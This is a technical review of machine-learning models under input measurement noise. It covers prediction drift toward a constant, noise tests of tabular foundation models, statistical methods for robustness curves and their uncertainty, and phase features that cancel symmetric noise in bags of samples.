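4. The biases then determine most of the output, and the output they produce alone is close to the best constant.

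They checked these steps in a four-layer network tested on rotated handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger network tested on noisy CIFAR-10 images. In the later layers, the signal after multiplication by the weights shrank as the shift grew, and a smaller share of the features lay in the weight matrix's main directions. Each network's output closely matched the best constant prediction when they set the features at a late layer to zero. A much larger ImageNet network showed the same trends on sketches and renditions.

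A weight matrix W turns a noisy input x + ε into Wx + Wε, which leaves the signal Wx intact and on average makes the total longer. Noise can therefore shrink the features only after they have passed through a nonlinear step, which fits the finding that the shrinkage appears in later layers. It also means a purely linear network can't drift to a constant under noise.

The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. Kang and colleagues prove that features can collapse in this way in simplified deep ReLU networks that separate two classes, but they do not prove it for regression.

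### Exceptions and normalisation

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions did not drift toward the constant. One used digit images deliberately altered to mislead the classifier. The shift score rose, but the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved further from the constant. The alterations probably pushed the features into the directions that the weights amplify most.

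The age model was the other exception. Blur moved its predictions towards the constant, as expected, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, moved them away. The features grew, and the model predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. This result matters for regression because it comes from their only test of added noise on a dataset with a continuous target. Noise that resembles a cue for the target can shift every prediction in the same direction, and the mean squared error then includes the square of that shift.

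An appendix compares networks with no normalisation, with layer normalisation and with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over many examples. All three showed the same trends on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. Layer normalisation changes how a small network behaves far from its data, but these image networks drifted even without it.

Ziomek and colleagues suggest why their results differ from these. When inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs of training examples are nearly at right angles to each other, and the condition for their proof of unlimited growth rarely holds. The theory of wide networks also predicts almost constant outputs for high-dimensional inputs of moderate size. Rocha and colleagues likewise limit their claim of divergence to regression networks without normalisation or a bounded output. Of these conditions, the number of input dimensions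 seems to matter most for the drift.

### When the drift limits the damage

If noise has destroyed all the information in the inputs but a network's predictions still have the same average and spread as the targets, its mean squared error is twice that of always predicting the average target, as with the sine wave under heavy noise. Halving the spread of the predictions reduces the error to 1.25 times this baseline, and if every prediction equals the average target, the error matches the baseline. Drift toward a constant prediction therefore limits the damage when the inputs have lost most of their information and the average prediction stays at the average target.

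Drift can't help if noisy inputs look like clean ones. With one Gaussian feature and noise of the same variance as the signal, even the best possible discriminator would have a shift score of only about 0.53, yet the model that predicts y = x already has the same error as the mean predictor. With 100 independent features of this kind, the score would be about 0.99, because the noise makes almost every input recognisably unusual.

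This is why small networks with one input behave so differently from image models. Most noisy readings still fall within the training range, where the network has learned to respond fully to the input. For the few that fall outside, its output follows a straight line or levels off. With no drift to limit it, the error can rise to several times its clean value. Recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, can also do worse than predicting a constant. *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment* adds Gaussian noise to their test inputs and reports that the share of variation explained can fall below zero at high noise levels.

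A kernel regressor with one input has a similar weakness, since its predictions return to the average only when a reading is several length scales from the data. But the analyst chooses the length scale and so knows where predictions start returning to the average. In a network, that point depends on the learned features and the type of noise, as the age model showed.

A network that drifts all the way to a constant prediction recovers no information, whereas the network that Paul and colleagues trained on noisy electron maps stayed accurate under heavy noise. A constant prediction can still be useful if it triggers a cautious action. In a reward experiment, Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, choosing any one class earned −3.5 on average, so a network that drifted to the constant abstained. An ordinary classifier almost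 never abstained, because it had no such option to fall back on.

### Models that predict from examples

Some pretrained models make predictions for a new dataset without further training. TabPFN, the best-known one for tables of numbers, is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic datasets. A user gives it new inputs and a table of examples with known targets, called the context, and it predicts the targets for the new inputs in one pass. Its predictions approximate an average over the processes that could have generated the context, weighted by how plausible each one is.

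Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the context and new inputs in each synthetic dataset came from the same process. The model can therefore fail without warning when the two differ. Its training favours predictions close to the best ones for noisy inputs when the context is equally noisy, but nothing prompts it to correct for noise that appears only in the new inputs. In principle, a user could fix this by adding noise to the context, which would act like training noise but require no refitting.

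Outside the range of the context, TabPFN neither continues a line nor reliably returns to the mean. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) gave it noise-free examples from one period of a sine wave and tested its predictions for the next. Its average absolute error was 226% of the wave's average absolute value, compared with 156% for an ordinary neural network and 100% for a constant prediction of zero. On a curve that kept rising, its predictions stayed within the range of the targets in the context. Replacing x with its sine and cosine reduced the error on the wave to 0.1%, because the test inputs then matched inputs in the context. These tests shifted the true inputs but added no measurement noise.

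Two studies with "noise" or "robustness" in their titles also leave measurement noise aside. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on synthetic problems with two classes and two informative inputs. They varied four things:

- the total number of inputs, from 4 to 512, by adding random ones unrelated to the target
- the number of inputs that were nonlinear functions of the informative ones, from 1 to 128
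- the number of training rows, from 1,500 to 12,000
- the share of wrong labels, from 0 to 35%

TabPFN's ability to rank the two classes stayed high throughout, which shows that it can ignore useless columns. But the informative inputs stayed exact and no test set was noisier than its training set, so the results don't show whether TabPFN can cope with errors in useful columns. Hu and Ghelichi leave the use of a model on "stressed" data to future work.

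*Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) studied regression on a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little random noise, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. It compared TabPFN with two general language models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, which received the examples as text. It tested changes that should not affect a prediction: renaming variables, reordering columns or rows, changing the text format, and rounding from 15 decimal places to 10.

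Renaming the variables changed GPT-4o-mini's average error by as much as 82% when it had ten examples, while TabPFN's error changed by only 0.2% to 3% on average. GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.87 with ten examples and 0.13 after further training on all 4,000. TabPFN's error with all 4,000 was 0.088, close to linear regression's 0.079.

Rounding is the only one of these changes that alters the input values, and it moves each by at most 0.00000000005. It still changed TabPFN's average error by 1.6% with 20 examples and by 0.2% with 4,000. A linear model's error would not visibly change. It is odd for a model to be sensitive to such a small change, but Liu and colleagues did not add noise to the test inputs, so this result doesn't show how the error grows with noise of a realistic size.

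More recent work comes closer. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) compares tabular regression models under different kinds and amounts of noise while keeping the rest of the data-generating process fixed. It reports that its own model keeps an advantage in most conditions. However, the noise is part of the data-generating process, so the comparison doesn't isolate noise that appears only at test. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that every model it tested loses accuracy under real shifts in three datasets, but it doesn't test added noise.

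*GOTabPFN* (2026), which adapts TabPFN to tables with very many columns, adds strong noise to the inputs. On the Colon dataset, which has only 62 samples, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.2%, a change from one error to three. When zeros replaced all the inputs, accuracy was 64.5%, equal to the larger class's share of the samples, which suggests that the model predicted that class every time. The noise test is weak evidence about regression, because a classifier's scores can weaken without changing the predicted class.

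## How is robustness measured across repeated noisy test sets?

A model's error on one noisy test set depends partly on chance, because each draw of noise changes the inputs differently. Researchers therefore repeat the test with new noise and report the average error and its spread. Law and colleagues used 100 noisy test sets in their aerosol experiment. The spread is easy to misread because noise is only one of several sources of uncertainty in the measured error.

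### The procedure

1. Fit the model, choose all its settings without using the test data, and then keep it fixed.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of each input feature on the training set. Choose a noise level s, so that the noise in each feature has s times that standard deviation.
3. Add an independent random error to every feature of every test input and leave the targets unchanged. If the inputs are bags, add a separate error to every sample in the bag.
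4. Compute the RMSE on this noisy copy of the test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. Report the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the RMSEs beside the clean RMSE and that of the mean predictor.
6. Do the same at other noise levels and plot the error against s, which gives a robustness curve.

Papers define the noise level differently. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) uses s as defined here. Law and colleagues instead draw each bag's noise variance at random between zero and a chosen multiple of the feature's variance. A multiple of 1 therefore gives noise with half the feature's variance on average, or an s of about 0.7. Both definitions make noise levels comparable across features with different units, but a real instrument's errors may not be proportional to a feature's spread. If the analyst knows the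 instrument's noise, it is better to use that.

Testers must also choose whether the errors in different inputs are independent. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) prefer noise with the same correlations as the features, so that the altered cases stay plausible. Correlated noise suits small changes in the true inputs, but errors from separate instruments are usually independent. The choice can greatly change the measured loss of accuracy. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, independent noise of variance 0.01 added 1.81 to the mean squared error (MSE) of the model with weights 10 and −9. If both inputs receive the same error, the noise adds only 0.01.

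Prakash R and colleagues also round noisy values of discrete features to whole numbers, and suggest moving values outside the observed range to its nearest edge. Rounding leaves a count unchanged unless the error is at least 0.5, so a low noise level may not test that feature. Moving out-of-range values to the edge removes the readings on which kernel regressors and neural networks differ most, so it is a poor choice for a test of noisy instruments.

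### What the percentile band covers

The band between the 5th and 95th percentiles shows how much the error varies between noise draws for one fitted model and one set of test examples. Suppose there are T test examples and K noisy copies. The average MSE over the copies has a variance of

(S + N/K)/T

S is the variance of expected squared error across test examples, and N is the variance of a single example's squared error over noise draws, averaged over test examples. The band reflects only N/T. More noise draws shrink the second term but don't change S/T.

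For example, suppose the target is y = x plus target noise of variance 1, and the model predicts x. If the test inputs contain noise of variance 0.1, the expected MSE is 1.1, with S = 2 and N = 0.42.

| Test examples | Typical band of the MSE over noise draws | Standard deviation of the average MSE between test samples |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.02 to 1.18 | 0.11 |
| 1,600 | 1.07 to 1.13 | 0.035 |
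| 16,000 | 1.09 to 1.11 | 0.011 |

With 160 examples and 100 noise draws, the average error on those examples has a standard error of 0.005. A new sample of 160 examples would typically change the average error by around 0.11. Without input noise, the band across noise draws has zero width, although the clean error is still uncertain.

The band narrows with the square root of T, and so does the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. More test data doesn't reduce the effect of the training data, because a different training set gives a different model. Even with a very large test set, two models with narrow, clearly separate bands can swap ranks when they are retrained on a new split.

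On the aerosol data, the clean RMSE of Law and colleagues' ridge regressions had a standard deviation of about 0.01 over ten splits into training and test sets. This is larger than the average gap of 0.006 between the version with Fourier features and the version with phase features. The noise bands in their aerosol plot leave out this variation because they come from one fitted version of each model. Their table for the galaxy-cluster data gives 5th and 95th percentiles over 10 data splits with 50 sets of random frequencies each, so those intervals don't measure the same thing as the noise bands.

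*The FID Lottery* (2026) gives a similar example from image generation. It measures the Fréchet inception distance, a score for the quality of generated images, on 10 sets of images from each of 25 training runs of one model. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images did. Generating ten times as many images would cut the variation within a run by a factor of √10 but would not change the differences between runs.

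Tuning is another source of variation, because a search for the best length scale or penalty can end at different values. Lehmann and Paromau (2025), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, measured such sources one at a time, with 500 to 1,000 training runs for each. The sources included the data split, the initial weights, the order of the data and the starting point of the tuning search. When the task was to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, just 25 data splits were enough to separate a neural network from boosted decision trees. The 90% confidence interval for the 90th percentile of the RMSE was 10.8 to 11.2 for the neural network and 9.8 to 10.2 for the trees.

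An analyst can include these sources by splitting the data again, retuning and refitting. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) studied how much repeated splitting improves an error estimate. In a simulated regression with 1,000 training examples, using 200 splits with ridge regression reduced the uncertainty from the test examples as much as making the test set 4.8 times as large. The factor was 15 for ridge regression on 50 random Fourier features. Averaging over many retrained models on one fixed split doesn't have this effect, because all the models are tested on the same examples.

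Using 20 train/test splits with five noisy test copies each takes as many noisy evaluations as using one split with 100 copies. The model must be fitted 20 times instead of once, but the spread of the results reflects far more of the real uncertainty. The spread still somewhat understates that uncertainty because the splits reuse the same data.

### How precise is a 95th percentile from 100 draws?

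Lehmann and Paromau describe how to compute an exact confidence interval for a percentile without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Each noise draw has a 95% chance of giving an error below the true 95th percentile, so the number of errors below it follows a binomial distribution. With 100 draws, there is a 95% probability that between 90 and 98 errors fall below the true percentile, which places it between the 90th and 99th smallest errors.

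With 100 draws, the confidence interval for the 95th percentile of error is wide, running from about the 90th to the 99th sorted value. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, those values lie about 1.2 and 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile lies 1.64 above it. With 1,000 draws, the interval runs from about the 936th to the 964th value, or from 1.5 to 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. New predictions from a fixed model usually take little compute, so 1,000 draws are often practical.

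A two-sided 95% interval requires at least 59 draws. With fewer, the chance that every error falls below the true percentile exceeds 5%, so the largest observed error can't serve as an upper limit.

### Comparing models on the same draws

An unlucky draw with many large errors usually hurts every model in a comparison. If the models are tested on the same noisy copies, this shared variation cancels in the difference between them. According to Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, using K shared runs instead of K separate ones lowers the variance of the average difference by 2/K times the covariance between the two models' results. If both results have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to a tenth, and separate runs would need ten times as many draws to match it.

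Sharma tested this on a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator) for both. The estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval excluded zero when the analysis paired the runs by seed (−0.052 to −0.027), but not when it treated them as independent (−0.097 to 0.018).

The benefit of shared draws depends on the covariance. It is small if one of the models hardly responds to the noise, and if the covariance is negative, they make the comparison less precise.

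Because of this correlation, one model can have the lower error on all 100 shared copies even though the bands overlap, so overlapping bands don't show that two models are equally good. The analyst should report the difference in error on each copy, or the share of copies on which each model has the lower error. Even if one model has the lower error on all 100 copies, that result applies only to these two fitted models on these test examples.

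Models tested with the same seed can still receive different noise. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that in simulations, a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not which event each number applies to. If one regressor uses a random number while making a prediction, all later noise can shift by one place. Saving the noisy test sets and giving the same files to every model avoids this. An analyst can also draw one set of standard Gaussian errors and multiply it by each noise level, so that fresh draws don't add bumps to the robustness curve.

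### Error against the target and change in the prediction

A noisy test can measure how far the predictions are from the targets, or how far they move from the clean predictions. Prakash R and colleagues use the second measure. For each test case, they take the root mean square of f(x + ε) − f(x) over many noise draws, then average over the cases. This measure doesn't use the targets, so it also works on unlabelled data.

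The two measures are connected. On each example,

noisy squared error = clean squared error + squared change + 2(f(x) − y)(f(x + ε) − f(x))

For small noise, the squared change averages to the slope term in the earlier formula for added error, and the last term averages to the curvature term. The curvature term is zero for a linear model.

A small change in the prediction is not enough for a good model. These are the values for the linear example y = x, with clean inputs and test noise both of variance 1:

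| Slope of the model | Clean MSE | Mean squared change | Noisy MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 (mean predictor) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that always predicts the mean is perfectly stable, but its predictions contain no information about individual cases. Prakash R and colleagues similarly note that a model whose predictions hardly move under large noise may be too flat to fit the data. They recommend their measure for comparing models under small noise, where large changes in the predictions point to an unstable fit or a genuinely steep relationship. Error against the target better measures how useful a model will be with noisy inputs.

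### Robustness as a percentile

Levene and Harris define robustness as the smallest value θ for which the noisy MSE is at most θ with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.05, which makes θ the 95th percentile of the MSE over noise draws. A lower θ means a more robust model. θ limits the average error over the test set, but individual predictions can be much worse.

θ depends on the number of test examples because the band narrows as the test set grows. If y = x and the model predicts x, θ is 45% above the expected MSE with 31 examples and 7% above it with 1,000. A small test set therefore makes a model look less robust on this measure.

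To compare datasets with different units, Levene and Harris divide θ by the clean MSE. They calculate this ratio for noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and fit an S-shaped curve, the Gompertz function:

ratio = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(s − c)))

The curve rises from a lower limit d to a ceiling a. It is steepest at the noise level c, and b controls how sharply it rises. The function fitted all the results closely, with an R² above 0.99. However, a close fit up to s = 1 is weak evidence for a ceiling beyond that point. A linear model's error grows with s² without a ceiling, whereas a network's error levels off if its predictions approach a constant.

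They tested one network on each of five datasets. Two were regressions with a single input: the US cancer death rate by calendar year from 1990 to 2020, and flu vaccination rates in 31 countries, with an ordered index as the input. The other three were classifications of heart disease, breast cancer and handwritten digits, for which they used a version of the Brier score instead of the MSE. These are the results with noise on every numeric value. The errors at s = 1 come from the fitted curves:

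| Dataset | Noise level at which the error doubles | Error at s = 1, as a multiple of the clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | above 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

### Why the index gives the wrong order

The last column is Levene and Harris's proposed index for ranking the datasets, where 1 is the most robust. The cancer-deaths model ranks first, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level of the five. The heart-disease model ranks fourth, although its error doesn't double even when the noise is as large as the spread of the features.

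The index removes the vertical scale of the fitted curves by rescaling each one so that its lower limit is 0 and its ceiling is 1. A dataset's score is the share of noise levels between 0 and 1 at which its rescaled curve lies below another dataset's, averaged over all the other datasets. At s = 0.5, the cancer-deaths error is about 26 times its clean value, but this is only 11% of the way to its ceiling of 242. The heart-disease error is 1.5 times its clean value, which is 37% of the way to its ceiling of 2.2. The cancer-deaths model scores better because its ceiling is so much higher.

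The index depends on when an error rises relative to its own final level, not on how much it rises. Adding a dataset to the comparison or removing one also changes the index. For the two regressions, Levene and Harris suggest using the noise level at which the error doubles as a practical limit. For the three classifications, they prefer the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest point. On the cancer-deaths curve, the knee comes at s = 0.41, where the error is already 18 times its clean value.

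Dividing by the clean error also makes accurate models look fragile. In a linear regression with one input, noise at s = 1 adds an error equal to the variance of the predictions. The MSE therefore rises to 100 times its clean value for a model that explains 99% of the variance in the target, but only doubles for one that explains 50%. Yet both models end up with the same MSE, equal to that of always predicting the mean.

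The heart-disease result is less impressive on an absolute scale. Its clean Brier score was 0.106, so θ at s = 1 is about 0.205. A constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the noise removed about two-thirds of the network's advantage over that baseline. Also, 19 of the 28 inputs were categorical and received no noise.

The two regressions are weak evidence about robustness in general, and Levene and Harris call them a proof of concept. Each fits a network with about 2,200 weights to 31 data points, and Levene and Harris tested both networks on the training points. The clean error is therefore probably lower than it would be on new points, which inflates every ratio on the curve. The noise also doesn't match a real source of error, because nobody measures the calendar year with a random error. One standard deviation of the year is about nine years, so the cancer-deaths error doubles when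 the recorded year is off by about six months.

### What to report

Under the checklist in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors must state which sources of variation their error bars cover and how they calculated them. They must also state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. A report of a noise test needs these details and several others:

- **Noise:** its distribution, its size in each feature, whether the errors are independent, and any features that the researchers rounded, limited or left unchanged.
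- **Errors:** the clean and noisy errors in the units of the target, with the mean predictor's error on the same plot. Ratios to the clean error can accompany these figures but can't replace them.
- **Repetitions:** the numbers of noise draws, test examples, data splits and fitted models behind each band, and whether the researchers repeated the tuning for each split.
- **Comparisons:** whether all models received the same noisy copies, and the spread of the differences between them.
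- **Stability:** the change in the predictions, separate from the error against the target.

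## Which representation cancels additive noise, and under what conditions?

When each input is a bag of samples, the analyst can choose features that additive noise barely changes, which keeps the robustness curve flatter. Law and colleagues built phase features for this purpose, keeping only the direction of each cosine-sine pair.

### Dividing out the noise

Let X be a sample from the clean distribution behind a bag, and let E be independent noise. At each frequency ω, the characteristic function of X + E is the product φ_X(ω)φ_E(ω). The phase function is the characteristic function divided by its own magnitude:

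ρ(ω) = φ(ω)/|φ(ω)|

Its magnitude is always 1, so it contains only an angle. The magnitude of a product is the product of the magnitudes, which gives

ρ of X + E = ρ of X · φ_E(ω)/|φ_E(ω)|

If φ_E(ω) is positive, the last factor equals 1 and the noise disappears. This holds for any amount of noise, and the analyst doesn't need to know its distribution.

Suppose the clean samples equal 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. At ω = 1, the average cosine is 2/3 + cos(1)/3 = 0.847 and the average sine is sin(1)/3 = 0.280. Gaussian noise of variance 1 multiplies both by exp(−1/2) = 0.607.

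| Samples | Fourier pair | Length | Phase pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.847, 0.280) | 0.892 | (0.949, 0.314) |
| With noise of variance 1 | (0.514, 0.170) | 0.541 | (0.949, 0.314) |

For a real bag, the analyst computes the Fourier features at m frequencies and divides each cosine-sine pair by its length, which gives 2m numbers. The noise can differ from bag to bag. Its variance can also differ between samples in the same bag, because an average of positive functions is still positive.

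### Which noise qualifies

If noise is symmetric about zero, its characteristic function is real at every frequency, because the sine terms average to zero. The function equals 1 at frequency zero and is continuous, so it can become negative only by passing through zero. Such noise is therefore SPD if its characteristic function never reaches zero.

Uniform noise fails this test. With variance 1, its characteristic function is sin(√3ω)/(√3ω), which first reaches zero at ω ≈ 1.81. At ω = 2.5 it is −0.21, so the noise reverses the direction of every phase pair at that frequency. Below 1.81 the factor is positive, so the phase pair in the example at ω = 1 would keep its direction under uniform noise too. An analyst who knows the largest possible error can keep all frequencies below the first zero. *Simulation-Based Inference with Convolutional Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Noisy Data* (Vashistha,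 Phillips and colleagues, 2026) treats rounding to the nearest whole number as uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, for which the first zero is at 2π.

Noise can be symmetric and take any value on the real line without meeting the condition, although Nghiem and Potgieter (2017), in *Density Estimation in the Presence of Heteroscedastic Measurement Error of Unknown Type*, describe the two as equivalent. For example, the condition fails for an instrument whose errors cluster equally around −1 and 1, with the same Gaussian spread around each, because the characteristic function of the noise contains the factor cos(ω), which is negative just above ω = π/2.

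The representation does not cancel systematic errors either. A constant offset b rotates each pair by the angle ωb. An error shared by all samples in a bag has the same effect on that bag, even if such errors average to zero over many bags. Skewed noise also rotates the pairs, by an angle that depends on the frequency. If the size of the noise depends on the clean value, the product rule fails. The clouds in the aerosol images probably break these conditions, because a cloud tends to brighten a pixel and hide what is below it, whereas SPD noise is as likely to lower a value as to raise it.

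### What the phase keeps and what it discards

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance and the third measures skewness. When independent variables are added, their cumulants add too, and symmetric noise has zero for every odd-numbered cumulant. Nghiem, Byrd and Potgieter (2018), in *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution*, give the phase function in terms of the odd cumulants κ₁, κ₃, κ₅ and so on. Where the series converges, the phase angle is

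κ₁ω − κ₃ω³/6 + κ₅ω⁵/120 − …

For the two-point example at ω = 1, the first three terms sum to 0.333 − 0.012 − 0.001 = 0.320 radians, which is the angle of the pair (0.949, 0.314). The mean accounts for nearly all of this angle. At low frequencies, a phase feature mostly measures the bag's mean, and information about the distribution's shape appears only at higher frequencies.

The series omits the variance and the other even cumulants. Every Gaussian distribution with mean μ has the phase function exp(iωμ), whatever its variance. If the target depends on the spread of such a bag, phase features remove the signal along with the noise. This is a concern for galaxy clusters, whose mass is usually estimated from the spread of their galaxies' velocities.

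Law and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between symmetric noise and symmetric signal. Removing both helps only if the noise would harm predictions more than the lost signal would improve them. In a talk on the method, *Approximate Kernel Embeddings of Distributions*, Sejdinovic (2018) calls it a "big modelling assumption" that only the remaining part of the distribution matters, and recommends using Fourier and phase features together. However, a model fitted to both kinds of feature on fairly clean training bags may put most of its weight on the Fourier features, so noisier test bags would still affect its predictions. Choosing the penalty on validation bags with added noise would discourage this.

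### Deconvolution with unknown noise

The idea comes from deconvolution, the task of recovering the distribution of a clean variable from noisy readings. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can divide the characteristic function of the readings by that of the noise. An analyst who doesn't know it can estimate it from repeated readings of the same cases, because the clean value cancels in the difference between two readings. *Methodology for non-parametric deconvolution when the error distribution is unknown* (Delaigle and Hall, 2016) presents a method that requires neither a known noise distribution nor repeated readings.

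Delaigle and Hall's method estimates the phase function from the noisy readings, which have the same phase function as the clean variable. It then searches for the lowest-variance distribution with that phase function. Independent symmetric noise always increases the variance, so the clean distribution should have the lowest variance of the candidates. To make the search practical, they place about 5√n points at random across the range of the n readings and adjust the probability of each point.

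This works only if the clean variable X has no symmetric part of its own. Delaigle and Van Keilegom explain in *Deconvolution with unknown error distribution* that if X is the sum of two independent parts Y and Z, and Z is symmetric, then the readings with noise E are Y + Z + E, and we cannot tell from them whether the symmetric noise is E, Z or their sum. Law and colleagues call a distribution indecomposable if no SPD component can be split off in this way.

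Delaigle's slides on *Methodology for Nonparametric Deconvolution When the Error Distribution Is Unknown* defend the assumption that the true distribution has no symmetric part by arguing that real distributions are irregular. Delaigle and Hall proved that a discrete distribution with randomly placed values has no such part, with probability one. But the proof rules out only an exact symmetric part. A distribution without one may still be nearly symmetric, and its phase function then contains little information beyond the location of its centre.

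### Linear regression with noisy inputs

Nghiem, Byrd and Potgieter applied the phase function to ordinary regression data, with one reading per target. Suppose y = β₀ + β₁X plus symmetric noise, and the reading is W = X + E. If both kinds of noise are SPD, then

ρ_y(ω) = exp(iωβ₀) · ρ_W(β₁ω)

The noise in the targets y and the noise in the readings W both cancel. The estimator chooses the intercept and slope β₁ that bring the two sides of the equation closest over a range of frequencies. Nghiem and colleagues prove that it converges to the true values and is approximately Gaussian in large samples. The third cumulant of y is β₁³ times that of W, so if these cumulants are 8 and 1, the slope is 2, however noisy the readings are.

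The clean input must be asymmetric, but it needn't be indecomposable, because the method never reconstructs the input's distribution. With a single input, the estimator compares only the overall distributions of the readings and the targets, without using which reading belongs to which target. All its information about the slope therefore comes from the asymmetry of those distributions and the assumption that the relationship is linear. *A Linear Errors-in-Variables Model with Unknown Heteroscedastic Measurement Errors* (Nghiem and Potgieter, 2023) combines this approach with equations for the means and variances. This version needs at least two readings per case and allows the noise variance to differ between cases.

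This method recovers the true slope, but as in the earlier example with y = x, that slope isn't the best one for predicting from a single noisy reading, because the reading still contains error. A bag avoids this problem because averaging over its samples makes the phase features nearly free of noise.

### A kernel and a network for bags

Phase features also define a similarity between two distributions P and Q, which a kernel regressor can use directly:

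K(P, Q) = average over ω of cos(τ_P(ω) − τ_Q(ω))

Here τ is the phase angle and the frequencies follow a chosen distribution, such as the Gaussian used in random Fourier features. Law and colleagues prove that this is a valid kernel. The quantity 2 − 2K, which they call the phase discrepancy, is the average squared distance between the two phase functions.

If two clean distributions are single points one unit apart, and the frequencies correspond to a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, then K is 0.607, the ordinary kernel value for the two points. Adding Gaussian noise to each distribution does not change K, even if the two noise variances differ. The similarity based on Fourier features, however, falls to 0.489 when both noise variances are 1.

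Law and colleagues considered another way to compare distributions, which measures how asymmetric the difference between a sample of P and a sample of Q is. SPD noise can't make a symmetric difference asymmetric, so the method suits testing whether two clean distributions are equal. It doesn't suit regression, because a regressor needs the size of the difference, and noise shrinks the measured asymmetry when the distributions differ.

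The simplest regressor draws the frequencies at random and fits a ridge regression to the phase features. Law and colleagues also describe a network that learns the frequencies. Each bag enters as a table of N samples with p numbers each, and the network processes it as follows:

1. It multiplies each sample by a table of p × m weights, whose columns are the m frequencies.
2. It takes the sine and cosine of each result.
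3. It averages these over the N samples, which leaves m pairs for the bag.
4. It divides each pair by its length.
5. Batch normalisation rescales the features, which speeds up training.
6. A final layer computes a weighted sum, which is the prediction.

Without step 4, this is a network on Fourier features. For the aerosol bags, N is 100 and p is 16, so 50 frequencies would need 800 weights in the first step and turn each bag into 100 numbers. Training adjusts the frequencies along with the other weights, so the network can move away from frequencies that don't help predict the target.

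### Why the relationship with the target stays the same

The phase function can undo the change in p(y | x) that distinguishes measurement noise from covariate shift. Let r be the phase function of the clean distribution behind a bag. SPD noise leaves r unchanged, so the model receives the same r with or without it. The noise doesn't affect the target either, so the distribution of y given r is the same at every noise level.

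If the target depends on the clean distribution only through the representation r, it still does when the clean bags come from a new population. The change in population then alters only how often each r occurs. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, so the theory of likelihood ratios applies again. The representation also loses no information about the target.

Suppose instead that the target also depends on something else, such as the variance of the bag. Then the best prediction from r is an average over the variances that occur with that r. Extra noise doesn't change this average while the clean population stays the same, so the model's error is higher at every noise level but doesn't grow with the noise. A new population can change the average. For example, if the clean bags at a new site have larger variances, a model that has learned the typical variance for each r will be wrong.

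### Finite bags

All of this applies to the population, in effect an infinitely large bag. With N samples, the averaged pair is typically about √((1 − |φ|²)/N) from its true position, where |φ| is its true length. For 100 samples and a short pair, that distance is about 0.1. Law and colleagues therefore call the invariance of real phase features approximate.

Noise shortens the pair, while the sampling error stays near 0.1. Dividing the pair by its length restores it to length one but enlarges the error by the same factor. When the true length is also about 0.1, direction errors of 40 degrees are common, so little of the phase is usable. If all the clean samples have the same value, Gaussian noise shortens the pair to 0.1 when σω is about 2.1.

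The next table shows the effect for bags of 100 samples whose clean value is always zero, so the clean pair is (1, 0). The last two columns give the mean squared distance between the noisy and clean pairs, using a Gaussian approximation for the sampling error.

| σω | True length of the noisy pair | Squared error, Fourier pair | Squared error, phase pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
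| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.80 |

Phase features are much more accurate under moderate noise, but Fourier features are better once σω exceeds about 2.3. Under heavy noise, a Fourier pair shrinks towards zero and stops influencing the prediction, but a phase pair becomes a full-length vector in a random direction, and the model still weights it like any other feature.

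Larger bags raise the limit slowly. The true length equals 1/√N when σω = √(ln N), so going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the limit from 2.1 to 3.0. The number of inputs matters more. With sixteen inputs and a length scale of ℓ, a typical frequency has length 4/ℓ, so noise with a standard deviation of about ℓ/2 in each input reaches the limit for 100 samples. The spread of the clean samples also shortens the pairs, which lowers the limit further.

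Low frequencies therefore remain reliable under noise but mostly measure the mean, while the frequencies that describe the shape become unreliable first. For a clean distribution with standard deviation 1 and skewness 1, the skewness turns the pair by about 0.17 radians at ω = 1. In a bag of 100, the sampling error of the angle is roughly 0.11 radians without noise. Noise of variance 1 raises it to roughly 0.19 radians, which is larger than the effect of the skewness. Each of these features is weak, although a regressor can combine many frequencies and many bags.

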